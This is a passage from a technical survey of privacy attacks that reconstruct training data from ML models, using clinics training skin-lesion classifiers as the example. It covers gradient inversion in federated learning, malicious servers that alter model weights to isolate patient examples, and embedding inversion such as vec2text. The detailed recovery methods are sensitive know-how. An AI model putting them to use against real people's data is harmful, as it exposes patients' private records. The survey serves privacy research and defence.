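| Bertran and colleagues | Weights after one deletion, public data | The deleted person's vector |
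| Balle and colleagues, linear models | All other training examples, the penalty λ | The missing example, exactly |
| Balle and colleagues, neural networks | All other training examples, initial weights, training method, thousands of similar images | The missing image |
| Maciazek and Allison | Training method, training-set size, a large collection of similar images | One image per class |
| Tian and colleagues | Initial weights, a rough idea of the training settings | Much of a small training set |

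The second set of weights in the deletion attack may be easy to get, but the attacker can't choose whose data to recover and has to wait for someone to ask for deletion. An attacker is much less likely to know all the other training examples, unless perhaps the attacker is an insider or a hospital that supplied nearly all the photographs.

Maciazek and Allison's attack is suited to a clinic that has published its training code, because public collections of skin photographs already exist. With 50 photographs in each class, the attack would probably produce little more than an image of a typical lesion. If the clinic added a class for a rare cancer with only one or two examples, the patients in that class would be much more exposed than the rest.

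## Recovering intermediate feature vectors from gradients

Several clinics can use federated learning to train one skin-lesion head without pooling their photographs. In each round, a central server sends out the current head, averages the updates that the clinics return and applies the average.

In the simplest version, FedSGD, a clinic sends the gradient of the loss on its photographs. In FedAvg, it takes several training steps and sends the total change in the weights. If it takes only one step, a server that knows the learning rate can calculate the gradient from that change.

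An honest-but-curious server follows this protocol and only studies what it receives. A malicious server also alters the model it sends out so that the clinics' replies reveal more information.

### Why a linear layer leaks its input

Consider one neuron in a fully connected layer, which computes z = w · x + b from its input x. Let δ be the neuron's error, meaning how fast the loss L rises as z rises. The chain rule gives

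∂L/∂w = δx and ∂L/∂b = δ.

A neuron's weight gradient is its error times its input, and its bias gradient is the error alone, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input. For example, if x = (2, 0, 1) and the error is −0.3, the weight gradient is (−0.6, 0, −0.3) and the bias gradient is −0.3, so their ratio is (2, 0, 1). The attacker doesn't need to know the label or the loss function. This works for any active neuron with a nonzero error, but an inactive ReLU neuron has a zero gradient and leaks nothing. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to work from 2017.

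x is the image itself in the network's first layer and a feature vector in deeper layers. The first layer of the clinics' head receives the embedding F(s), so the server can recover a photograph's embedding exactly, including its length, from the gradient for that photograph alone.

This leak is much stronger than the one from trained weights. The attack works at any point in training, with or without weight decay, and on linear probes. The photograph doesn't have to be near the decision boundary, but its error must be large enough not to round to zero. If the layer has no bias, the weight gradient still gives the embedding's direction. However, the attacker needs access to the messages between the clinics and the server.

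### What a batch does to the gradient

A clinic normally computes one gradient for a whole batch of photographs. For a batch of n, a neuron's gradients are

∂L/∂w = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢxᵢ and ∂L/∂b = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ.

Suppose the batch contains x₁ = (2, 0, 1) with error −0.3 and x₂ = (0, 3, 1) with error 0.1. Without the factor 1/n, which cancels in the ratio, the weight gradient is (−0.6, 0.3, −0.2) and the bias gradient is −0.2. The ratio is now (3, −1.5, 1), which equals 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ and is neither photograph's feature vector. Another neuron, with different errors, gives a different mixture of the same two vectors.

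To separate the photographs, the attacker needs at least as many different mixtures as there are photographs. A head with 500 hidden units can supply up to 500, but a two-class linear probe supplies only one per round. Several rounds might make up for this if the clinic uses the same photographs in each, because the frozen backbone produces the same embeddings every time while the errors differ slightly. But if the errors change slowly, the mixtures will be almost identical and rounding may hide the differences.

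Linear probes with more classes can leak a feature vector without any unmixing. As in the attack on deletions, the error at a class's output is p − 1 for the correct class and p for any other, where p is the predicted probability. Suppose x₁ belongs to class A and gets probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for classes A, B and C, while x₂ belongs to class B and gets 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The weight gradients are then:

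- Class A: −0.6x₁ + 0.1x₂
- Class B: 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂
- Class C: 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂

The gradient for class A is almost a rescaled copy of x₁. *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (2022) uses the gradient of each correct class as an estimate of the feature vector with that label. The estimate fails for class B because the probe already classifies x₂ well, so the class B gradient contains more of x₁ than of x₂. As with the attack on trained weights, the examples that the head classifies least well are the most exposed.

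*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested a case close to that of the clinics. Clients trained only a ten-class linear head on 1,280-dimensional embeddings of simple drawings, computed by a frozen backbone. The honest-but-curious server received one update based on five drawings, chosen from those hardest for the model to classify. It recovered all the labels, but only with careful tuning. The images it reconstructed looked like typical drawings of each class and had an average structural similarity of only 0.13 to the private ones. When the server received only the average update of five or ten clients, its estimates of label frequencies were 75% accurate, worse than the 80% from assuming that all labels were equally common.

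### The Cocktail Party Attack

Kariyappa and colleagues noticed that each neuron's gradient in a fully connected layer is a different mixture of the layer's inputs, much as microphones placed around a party record different mixtures of the same voices. Let X be a matrix with one embedding per row, and G a matrix with one neuron's gradient per row. Then G = AX, where the matrix A contains the unknown errors. The attacker looks for an unmixing matrix U such that UG recovers the rows of X.

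They find U with independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals. After centring the gradients and rescaling them to remove correlations, the attack adjusts U to satisfy three requirements:

- The values in each recovered vector should not follow a bell curve. Mixing independent signals usually brings their values closer to one.
- The rows of U should point in different directions, so that the search doesn't recover the same example several times.
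- Each recovered vector should look like a plausible input.

For images, the last requirement means smoothness, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The coordinates of an embedding have no such neighbours. Kariyappa and colleagues instead use the fact that the embedding comes from ReLU units, so many of its coordinates are zero and none are negative. In the example above, x₁ and x₂ each contain a zero and no negative numbers, while the mixture (3, −1.5, 1) contains both positive and negative numbers and no zeros. The attack therefore rewards vectors with many values near zero and penalises vectors that contain both positive and negative values.

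The attack has to allow vectors that are entirely negative, because independent component analysis can't determine the sign. Reversing the signs of both an embedding and its errors leaves every mixture unchanged. An attacker recovering images can look at both versions and choose, while one recovering ReLU embeddings can flip any vector that comes out negative.

Neither prior suits the heads that Oz and colleagues attacked, whose standardised transformer embeddings contain few zeros and both positive and negative values. The bias gradients could at least determine the sign and length of each recovered vector, as the constant feature did in the attack on deletions. The attacker would apply U to the bias gradients as well and divide each recovered vector by the corresponding entry of the result.

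The size of the search doesn't depend on the length of the inputs, because U has only n rows and n columns. For a batch of 64 small photographs with 12,288 values each, the attack adjusts 4,096 numbers. Gradient matching, the older approach, adjusts all 786,432 values in a batch of dummy images until their gradient matches the observed one.

Kariyappa and colleagues first attacked a small network that takes pixels directly. They measured results with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is zero for identical images. With 32 photographs, the full method scored 0.081. The score rose to 0.092 without the bell-curve requirement, 0.368 without smoothness and 0.546 without the requirement that the rows of U differ. The method therefore depends more on preventing duplicates and on prior knowledge of the inputs than on the bell-curve requirement, the statistical idea behind it.

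The attack could separate larger batches when the inputs were longer. It scored 0.197 on a batch of 32 images with 3,072 values each, and a similar 0.232 on a batch of 128 images with 12,288 values each. In both cases, the number of values per image was 96 times the batch size. At the same ratio, an embedding of 768 numbers would allow a batch of only eight, although better priors might raise that limit.

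### Results up to batches of 1,024

Kariyappa and colleagues attacked VGG-16, a pretrained convolutional network, by inverting the separated embeddings. They searched for images that matched each embedding, penalizing rough images, and could also require each image to reproduce the observed gradient. The table gives the average LPIPS (lower is better) over five batches of ImageNet photographs.

| Attack | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
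|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 0.536 | 0.594 | 0.609 | 0.652 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Unmixing, then inversion | 0.483 | 0.493 | 0.479 | 0.495 | 0.507 | 0.509 |
| Both combined | 0.392 | 0.430 | 0.423 | 0.469 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

The attack works even if the server only observes. Most recovered embeddings had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the real ones, and the image scores hardly changed between batch sizes of 32 and 1,024. Most of the remaining error must therefore come from inverting the embeddings, as Oz and colleagues' own images also suggested.

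The results are weaker evidence about the clinics' head than the batch sizes suggest. The embedding that enters VGG-16's first fully connected layer has 25,088 numbers, a sixth as many as the photograph, and the layer has 4,096 neurons. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that smaller embeddings may be harder to invert and that the attack fails if the batch has more examples than the layer has neurons.

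### Exact separation from ReLU zeros

If a ReLU follows the fully connected layer, an attacker can sometimes separate a batch exactly. *SPEAR* (2024) uses the zeros in the table of errors, A. An example contributes no error to a neuron that it doesn't activate, so about half the entries in each column of A are zero. A wrong unmixing produces columns with hardly any zeros. The attacker can therefore recognise the right one without assuming anything about the embeddings, which may be dense and contain both positive and negative values.

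The original method repeatedly picks n − 1 neurons at random, looking for a set that one example leaves entirely inactive. For any given example in a batch of 24, a random set has about a one in 8 million chance of qualifying, so the running time grows exponentially with batch size. *SPEAR++* (2025) replaces random selection with a gradual search for columns whose absolute values have the smallest possible sum, which favours zeros. It repeats the search from a million random starting points and uses the bias gradients to set the columns' scale.

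The table shows how often the new method reconstructed a batch of small colour images almost perfectly.

| Neurons in the layer | Batch size | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

These tests used the first layer of a network, but the same calculation on a deeper layer gives feature vectors. The clinics' head has the right structure for this, with 768 inputs and 500 ReLU units. Judging by the table, the server could probably separate a few dozen photographs but not a hundred.

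The attacker can also check the recovered vectors by passing them through the layer, where they should activate exactly the neurons for which the gradient implies an error. A perfect match is good evidence that the vectors are real. Someone attacking a head's trained weights has no comparable test.

### Affine combinations

In the two-photograph example, the ratio was 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, whose coefficients add up to 1. They always do, because dividing by the bias gradient divides each error by the sum of the errors. Such a combination is called affine. All affine combinations of two vectors lie on the line through them, whereas their linear combinations fill a plane through the origin. For n embeddings, searching only affine combinations reduces the search from n dimensions to n − 1.

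Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, present this as a new observation. Diana and colleagues had already written out the same coefficients in 2025, but Bouros and Liavas use them to constrain the search. Their attack again assumes that the server only observes. It treats the fully connected layers of VGG-16 as a separate model and looks for embeddings that reproduce that model's gradient. The "hard" version searches only inside the subspace, while the "soft" version penalises distance from it.

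The table gives the average cosine similarity between recovered and real embeddings for the hard version and for their own run of the Cocktail Party Attack.

| Attack | Labels | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and colleagues | Not used | 0.948 | 0.922 | 0.919 |
| Linear constraint | Unknown | 0.922 | 0.791 | 0.614 |
| Affine constraint | Unknown | 0.964 | 0.792 | 0.622 |
| Linear constraint | Known | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.957 |
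| Affine constraint | Known | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.723 |

Knowing the labels mattered far more than the choice of constraint. The affine constraint helped with small batches but did worse than the linear one on larger batches with known labels. VGG-16 distinguishes 1,000 classes, so guessing the labels of a batch is hard. With two classes, an attacker could simply try every possible number of suspicious lesions.

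The attacker can usually read the batch size from the number of independent rows in the gradient. Overestimating it did little harm and often helped. When Bouros and Liavas searched for 32 embeddings in a batch of 16, the similarity for the linear constraint with unknown labels rose from 0.922 to 0.999. However, they scored only the best 16 vectors and assumed an attacker could discard the rest, which is easy with pictures but not with embeddings. The method also needs enough active neurons. In one network that took pixels directly, a layer had ten or fewer active neurons, and the constrained searches did much worse than the Cocktail Party Attack on batches of 32 or more.

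*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov et al., 2026) applies the linear constraint to language models. The gradient of an attention layer reveals the subspace that contains the vectors of all the words in a batch. The attack adjusts word embeddings until the resulting vectors in several layers fall inside the corresponding subspaces. Here too, the attacker only needs to observe. The attack tolerates small errors in the gradients because it measures distance from the subspaces instead of testing whether a word fits exactly.

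### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can avoid most of the unmixing by arranging for each neuron to respond to different examples. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, assume a server that can set every weight and bias but can't change the architecture. Their attack recovers the activations entering a fully connected layer and then reconstructs the images:

1. The server gives every neuron in the layer the same incoming weights w but a different bias, so that each neuron switches on at a different value of w · h, where h is the vector entering the layer. It spaces these thresholds so that an example is equally likely to fall between any two neighbours.
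2. A client trains on this model and returns its gradients.
3. The server subtracts the gradients of neighbouring neurons. If only one example lies between their thresholds, everything else cancels.
4. The server divides the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient to get h, and then solves for the image.

Suppose h₁ = (2, 0, 1) activates two neighbouring neurons, while h₂ = (0, 3, 1) activates only one of them. Their errors are 0.2 and −0.1. The neuron that both activate has a weight gradient of (0.4, −0.3, 0.1) and a bias gradient of 0.1. The other neuron has a weight gradient of (0.4, 0, 0.2) and a bias gradient of 0.2. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves (0, −0.3, −0.1) for the weights and −0.1 for the bias. Dividing the weight difference by the bias difference gives (0, 3, 1), which is h₂. h₁ cancels only if it has the same error at both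 neurons, which the server can arrange through the weights of the next layer.

*Scale-MIA* (2023) separates examples in a similar way and, according to Gong and colleagues, converts the activations into images with a decoder trained on part of the training data. Gong and colleagues don't need this data. They fill the first convolutional layer with random weights and make the later convolutional layers pass their input through unchanged. Each activation is then roughly a randomly weighted sum of pixels, with ReLU setting negative sums to zero.

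To solve for the pixels, they use the fact that a photograph has a compact description in terms of spatial frequencies, as in JPEG compression. They write the image as x = Ψα, where Ψ is a fixed table of frequency patterns and most entries of α are close to zero. With W and b as the weights and biases of the random layer, they minimise

‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μWΨα − μb‖₂.

The first term is the sum of the absolute values in α, which favours descriptions with few patterns. The second term measures how badly the image explains the activations. μ describes how close the layers before h are to linear.

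Their bound on the error in α is, up to a constant factor,

(σ√(s log(d/s)) + η) / √m + |μ − 1| ‖α‖₂,

where s is the number of nonzero entries in α, d its length and m the number of useful activations. The quantities σ and η measure the nonlinearity. Quadrupling the number of activations halves the first part of the bound but has no effect on the second. For ordinary random weights, μ falls towards zero after a few layers, which is why the server makes the later layers pass their input through.

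Gong and colleagues calculate a mean squared error of at most about 0.25, which they equate with a PSNR of at least 54 dB. That conversion is correct for pixel values from 0 to 255. But their method assumes inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1, where the same mean squared error would correspond to a typical error of half a standard deviation, so the guarantee may be much weaker than it looks.

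The measured results are far better than the bound requires. The table gives the average PSNR for a four-layer convolutional network, where 100 dB means practically no error. HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions, and Lung-Colon contains images of tissue samples.

| Images | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 105.3 | 94.2 | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 37.1 |
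| ImageNet | 104.9 | 90.7 | 41.6 |
| HAM10000 | 120.9 | 70.0 | 37.7 |
| Lung-Colon | 106.6 | 67.4 | 33.1 |

The strongest earlier attack that also altered the model scored between 13 and 18 dB in the same tests. An average in decibels can mislead, though, because a few perfect reconstructions raise it greatly even if others fail. Gong and colleagues also attacked text and audio.

Real photographs are only approximately sparse, so reconstructing one from too few activations should leave a visible error. Scores near 100 dB suggest that the convolutional layers produced plenty of activations and that the attack hardly depended on sparsity. A summary vector of 768 numbers would be harder to work from. By the formula s log(d/s), ignoring the constant, it would be enough to recover only about 100 frequency patterns from a photograph of 150,528 values, which would give a blurred outline.

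The clinics would also notice if the server replaced their public backbone with random weights, since they have their own copy. The server could still apply the first three steps to the head's hidden layer to get exact embeddings, then invert them through the real backbone. This also leaves clear traces, because ordinary training doesn't produce a layer of neurons with identical weights. Guo and colleagues consider attacks that alter the model impractical for this reason, while Gong and colleagues argue that clients generally trust the weights they receive.

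With more rounds, a malicious server can separate much larger batches. Diana and colleagues moved the thresholds from round to round until each example lay between its own pair, and perfectly recovered batches of up to 4,096 examples. The method requires the client to use its whole dataset in every round and the embeddings to stay the same between rounds, as they would on a frozen backbone. The attack can fail when two examples lie very close together, and the server can't detect the failure. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds an algebraic test that certifies when exactly one example lies between two thresholds.

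### Low-rank adaptation of vision transformers

Clinics can adapt the backbone without retraining all of it by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices whose width is the rank r. The gradient of the matrix next to the input contains at most r independent linear combinations of the layer's inputs. A standard vision transformer represents each photograph with 197 patch and summary vectors, so at rank 128 the server receives at most 128 combinations of the 197 vectors from a single photograph.

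In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) reconstruct images without trying to recover these vectors. Their server searches an image generator's codes for a picture that reproduces the shared gradient. They assume that the server knows the labels and has a generator trained on similar images. With ordinary LoRA gradients, the reconstructed pictures often had distorted or shuffled patches, because different arrangements of the patches produce nearly the same gradient.

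To prevent this, the server adds trainable positional embeddings, which encode where each patch belongs, to the transformer's layers. Each embedding receives a separate gradient for its position, so the server learns where in the image an error came from. The table gives the average PSNR for one image per gradient, with and without these embeddings.

| Images | Ordinary LoRA | With added positional embeddings |
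|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 dB | 25.9 dB |
| CelebA faces | 11.7 dB | 19.5 dB |
| Cars | 9.0 dB | 20.8 dB |

Badiya and colleagues call the server honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture and doesn't tamper with the weights. But the server also designs the model to include the parts that leak, so only the scores for ordinary LoRA show what a server that only observes could do. Reducing the rank to 16 didn't stop the attack. Larger batches weakened it, and the added embeddings gave much smaller gains at 16 or 32 images than at one or four. When clients with 16 images each took several training steps before replying, the improved attack reached only 13 to 14 dB.

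All the images in these experiments were at most 128 by 128 pixels. Guo and colleagues had found in 2025 that attacks on this kind of lightweight fine-tuning worked reasonably well on small images but failed on high-resolution ImageNet photographs.

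## Leakage of text, audio and tabular data

Suppose the clinic also trains a small head to pick out urgent referral letters, using one embedding per letter from a public text model. The attack on the photograph head doesn't involve an image until its last step, so it might work on this head too. Oz and colleagues suggest this when they list the first reconstruction of "non-visual data", meaning feature vectors, among their contributions.

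All of those vectors came from photographs of food, animals and plants, and Oz and colleagues judged the results mainly by turning the vectors back into pictures. Their claim to be first holds at most for recovering embeddings of real data from trained weights alone. Kariyappa and colleagues had already recovered image embeddings from gradients in 2022. In the same year, Haim and colleagues recovered 20 synthetic points in the plane, unrelated to images, from a network's weights.

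### What the argument assumes

The attack's first step searches for embeddings that would account for the head's weights, and its equations are not specific to images. If the clinic replaces photographs with letters, the attacker should only need a different decoder for the second step.

The equations apply to any vectors, but the attack also needs a head with a hidden ReLU layer, trained with weight decay on a small training set. A head for letters could easily meet all three conditions. But many people instead train a linear probe on text embeddings or fine-tune the whole language model, and many classifiers for tabular data are decision trees, which don't have weights of this kind.

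It is less certain that the search would end near the real vectors. *No Prior, No Leakage* found that the attack gets worse as the attacker knows less about where the data lie. Here text embeddings may actually help the attacker, because many text models scale every embedding to length 1. The equations alone often leave the length of a recovered vector open, and this would settle it. Standardisation wouldn't prevent that. If m is the average embedding stored in the head and s the list of standard deviations, a correct candidate x̂ has to satisfy

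‖s ∘ x̂ + m‖ = 1,

where ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The average of different unit vectors is shorter than 1, so for any given direction of x̂, exactly one positive length satisfies this equation.

Tables with few columns could also help the attacker. A hundred image embeddings leave most of their 768 dimensions unused, which allows false solutions arbitrarily far from the true data. A hundred records with ten columns normally span all ten dimensions, so the theorem about unlimited distance doesn't apply. Haim and colleagues recovered all 20 of their two-dimensional points, which likewise spanned both dimensions. Columns that can only be 0 or 1 would let the attacker round off small errors.

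The attacker then has to pick out the good candidates. Clustering works on any set of vectors in principle, but Oz and colleagues tested it only on image embeddings and pixels. Finally, the decoder has to work from an approximate vector, but most research on decoding text starts with exact embeddings.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) object to the whole approach in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. Reconstruction methods for images use gradients to adjust the input gradually, but a language model looks up each word in a table, and this lookup has no gradient. The objection holds for attacks that search for the words directly, but not for the first step of an attack on a head, because the head's inputs are lists of numbers that can change gradually. It applies again only if the attacker wants to recover the words from those inputs.

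### No test on a text classifier's head

No published study appears to have recovered a text classifier's training embeddings from the weights of its head. Buzaglo and colleagues listed text as an open problem in 2023.

Some related attacks target text classifiers. *Text Revealer* (2022) tries to reconstruct private training texts from fine-tuned versions of BERT and the smaller TinyBERT. The attacker has access to the model's internals and knows what kind of text the model was trained on, but searches for the training texts using the classifier's prediction scores rather than equations for the weights.

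The benchmark by Wen and colleagues includes two attacks on text. One trains a decoder for the embeddings of a fine-tuned text model. The other fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 for 20 epochs and then checks whether it completes a training text when given the first three words. Neither attack recovers an embedding from a head.

### Guessing and correcting

Much more research covers the second step, where the attacker already has an embedding and wants the text. The best-known method is vec2text, from 2023. As *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* describes it, the method uses two language models with 220 million parameters each:

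1. The first model, the inverter, takes the embedding and writes an initial guess.
2. The attacker embeds this guess with the same embedding model that produced the target.
3. The second model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the words of the guess. It then writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the cosine similarity to the target stops rising.

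If the letter reads "biopsy confirmed melanoma on left shoulder", the first guess might be "the biopsy found skin cancer on her shoulder". The difference between the two embeddings indicates roughly how the guess differs in meaning from the letter, and the corrector can change the words accordingly. In its strongest setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word, where a token is a word or part of one.

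This loop depends on an accurate target. Suppose an attack on the head recovers a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the letter's true embedding. The original letter would score 0.75 against the recovered vector, and the loop would rank any text that scores 0.8 above it. It could return a fluent letter about a similar case.

### Moving between embedding spaces

Later methods differ mainly in what the attacker needs. The table follows the descriptions in *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026). A pair is a text and its embedding.

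| Method | What the attacker needs besides the target embedding | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text (2023) | Queries to the embedding model, many pairs | Guesses the text and corrects it |
| GEIA (2023) | Queries, texts similar to the target | Trains a language model to write the text directly |
| TEIA (2024) | A small leaked set of pairs, no queries | Trains an imitation of the embedding model and inverts that |
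| ZSInvert (2025) | Queries | Lets a language model propose texts and keeps those closest to the target |
| ALGEN (2025) | Queries, a few leaked embeddings | Translates the embedding into the attacker's own space |
| Zero2Text (2026) | Queries | Lets a language model propose texts and learns a translation during the search |

In ALGEN, the attacker first trains a decoder for their own embedding model, using public text. They then need a single matrix W that translates the target model's embedding v of a text into their own model's embedding u of the same text, so that vW ≈ u.

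For example, suppose two texts have target embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker's model gives them (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The matrix that fits both pairs maps any (a, b) to (−b, a). It maps an unknown text's target embedding (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6), which the attacker's decoder can turn into words.

Two pairs are enough here because the vectors have two coordinates. For embeddings of 1,536 numbers, translating every direction exactly would take at least 1,536 independent pairs. ALGEN uses only a few, so it relies on the texts of interest lying in a much smaller part of the space.

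Zero2Text translates the other way, from the attacker's space into the target's. It learns the matrix by ridge regression and updates it during the search. This presumably lets the attacker rank many candidate sentences without paying to embed each one.

Reconstruction is still rough when the attacker has little access. On news articles embedded by an OpenAI model, the texts TEIA reconstructed had an average cosine similarity of 0.43 to the originals, compared with 0.12 for GEIA. TEIA's developers ran this comparison.

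Someone attacking the clinic's classifier head would usually know the text model, since they need it to run the classifier. A search system's operator may keep its model secret, but Raelijohn and colleagues found a way to identify it. They send the same query to the real system and to copies built on each candidate model, then rule out every candidate that returns a different set of documents. This works if the documents are public and the true model is among the candidates.

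### Tests on commercial embedding models

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* tested vec2text on two commercial embedding models and an older open one, GTR-base. For each model, it trained an inverter and a corrector on about 8.8 million web passages. Training took about 62 hours on five graphics processors for the OpenAI model. The test texts were 60 to 80 characters long, with 800 in each category, and the attack made at most five corrections. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces.

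| Texts | GTR-base (768 numbers) | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small (1,536) | Mistral mistral-embed (1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related requests | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General requests | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| Paraphrases of the general requests | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not medical records such as referral letters, which are far longer and less predictable. Many health-related requests follow a standard form, like "What are the symptoms of...", which may make them easier to guess. The study didn't measure how much text the decoder could recover without the embedding, but it could hardly guess a whole 70-character sentence, so most of the exact matches must depend on the embedding.

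The longest embeddings gave the highest scores, but the models also differ in their training, so length may not be the reason. The study didn't measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or diagnoses, which a reconstruction can get wrong even when most of the sentence is right.

### Clinical trials

Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, decoded longer medical texts, using published clinical trial abstracts that averaged 304 tokens. They extended the language model Llama 3.1 with a small network that maps an abstract's embedding into the model's input space. They trained the model on about 190,000 abstracts, then used it to reconstruct abstracts outside the training set from their embeddings alone.

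The new model reconstructed abstracts with an average cosine similarity to the originals of up to 0.87. Vec2text scored 0.77 after further training on the same abstracts. It reached 0.82 when given a separate embedding for each section of an abstract, which is more information than the new model had.

Two different trials of the same drug can also have similar embeddings, so a score of 0.87 doesn't show that the model got the doses or results right. Ondov and colleagues decoded vectors that belonged to no real trial, such as points between two embeddings, and obtained plausible abstracts. They did this to explore hypothetical trials, but an attacker could be misled in the same way, since a false solution halfway between the embeddings of two patients' letters could decode into a convincing letter.

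The model can answer questions about an embedding without reproducing the text. Ondov and colleagues trained it to write a plain-language summary of a trial and to list what two trials have in common. An attacker with an imprecise vector might get more reliable information by asking such questions than by reconstructing the full text.

### Text and audio from joint training

Some attacks recover training text from data that parties exchange while training a model together. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) studies this risk for language models whose training parties pass intermediate activations to one another. The attack used these activations to reconstruct the fine-tuning texts of three language models. Scores for matching single words ranged from above 0.7 to nearly 0.95.

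A language model's activations contain a vector for every token, while a head receives only a single vector for a letter. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that an attacker can therefore work through a text one position at a time and check each token exactly.

Gong and colleagues also tested their attack, in which a malicious server recovers activations from gradients, on audio and text. Reconstructions of spoken digits had an average PSNR of 58.6 dB for a batch of 32 and 45.8 dB for a batch of 64, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.1% and 0.5% of the signal's range. On Wikipedia text, the attack's word accuracy exceeded that of the strongest earlier attack by 5.8% for batches of 32 and 15.7% for batches of 64.

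These results partly support the argument that a new kind of data needs only a new decoder. Gong and colleagues used the same frequency patterns as building blocks for sound as they had for images. For text, they replaced these with patterns learned from a public table of word vectors and left the rest of the method unchanged. However, the server had chosen the network's weights to make the network easy to invert. If a clinic classified voice recordings with a pretrained speech model, the embeddings would be much harder to invert.

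### Deleted census records

The second step can be unnecessary for tabular data. If a model takes a person's age, working hours and schooling directly as inputs, the recovered vector is that person's record.

Bertran and colleagues tested their attack for recovering deleted records on 2018 census data from New York, California and Texas. They trained models to predict people's income, removed one person at a time, retrained, and compared the two sets of weights. They recovered the deleted records almost perfectly with ridge regression. They did about as well when the model used random Fourier features of the record, although the attacker then had to invert those features.

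The regression models explained only 28% to 35% of the variation in income, so a model can leak a record almost completely even if it predicts poorly.

Recovery was less exact when the task was to classify people as having a high or low income. Many records still came back with high similarity from logistic regression. The attack had more trouble with support vector machines, which use a different loss. With random Fourier features, it did about as well there as simply picking the public record whose predictions changed most. The loss function may explain part of this. The gradient of the squared hinge loss they used is

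−2y · max(0, 1 − y(x · β)) · x,

which is zero for anyone whose margin is at least 1. Deleting such a person barely changes the weights, so the difference between the two models contains almost nothing about them.

Bertran and colleagues measured success by cosine similarity, which can be misleading for tables. If a record has an age of 40 and an occupation code of 4,000, a reconstruction with an age of 70 and the same code has a similarity of 0.99997, because the code is so much larger than the age. The measure is meaningful only if the columns have similar scales.

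This is direct evidence that trained weights can leak tabular data, but the attacker needs two versions of the model. It doesn't show that the KKT attack would recover records from a single version.

### Finding substitutes for unknown training text

Morris and colleagues avoid the difficulty of searching for words by choosing from texts that already exist. Their attacker has a language model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, θ₀ and θ_f, but none of the fine-tuning data. The attack works as follows:

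1. Collect a large set of public texts. If the model is a classifier, label them with the fine-tuned model.
2. For each text, calculate the change in the weights that one training step on it would cause. To save computation, use only the last layer and compress the result to 4,096 numbers.
3. Choose texts one by one so that their combined change points from θ₀ towards θ_f. Repeat the comparison at points between the two sets of weights, as a substitute for the missing checkpoints.

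Choosing the texts that individually best match the weight change works badly, because they tend to be alike. Suppose the weights moved in the direction (1, 1), and three texts would cause changes of (1, 0.3), (1, 0.2) and (0, 1). The first two are the best individual matches, but their sum, (2, 0.5), has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with (1, 1). The first and third sum to (1, 1.3), which has a similarity of 0.99.

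Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on three classification tasks, then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new classifier on them. The table gives the new classifiers' accuracy.

| Training texts | News topics | Encyclopedia categories | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| Best individual fits | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| Chosen by the attack | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
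| The real training data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

The selected passages were useful substitutes for the real training texts, but they were not much closer to them than random passages were. On the news task, the distance between the two sets was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages and 0.685 when Morris and colleagues replaced the whole selection with real training texts. The attack therefore reveals what kind of data would produce the model, which may matter to a company that wants to keep its dataset secret, but it reveals little about any one person.

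That could change if the training texts are in the public collection. Morris and colleagues mixed the training texts into it, and the selection came closer to the training data as the share of training texts rose. An attacker might therefore be able to find leaked documents that a model was trained on.

The method needs the initial weights, so it would work better against a public language model that the clinic had fine-tuned on its letters than against the clinic's model head.

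### Harm without decoding

An attacker may be able to harm a patient without reconstructing the text of a letter. Suppose a former employee has copies of 10,000 letters from the region and wants to know which ones the clinic used. They can embed each letter with the public text model and compare the results with a vector recovered from the head. The right letter only has to be closer to that vector than the other 9,999 are. If its similarity is 0.75 and no other letter exceeds 0.6, the match is clear, even though 0.75 may be too low to recover the wording.

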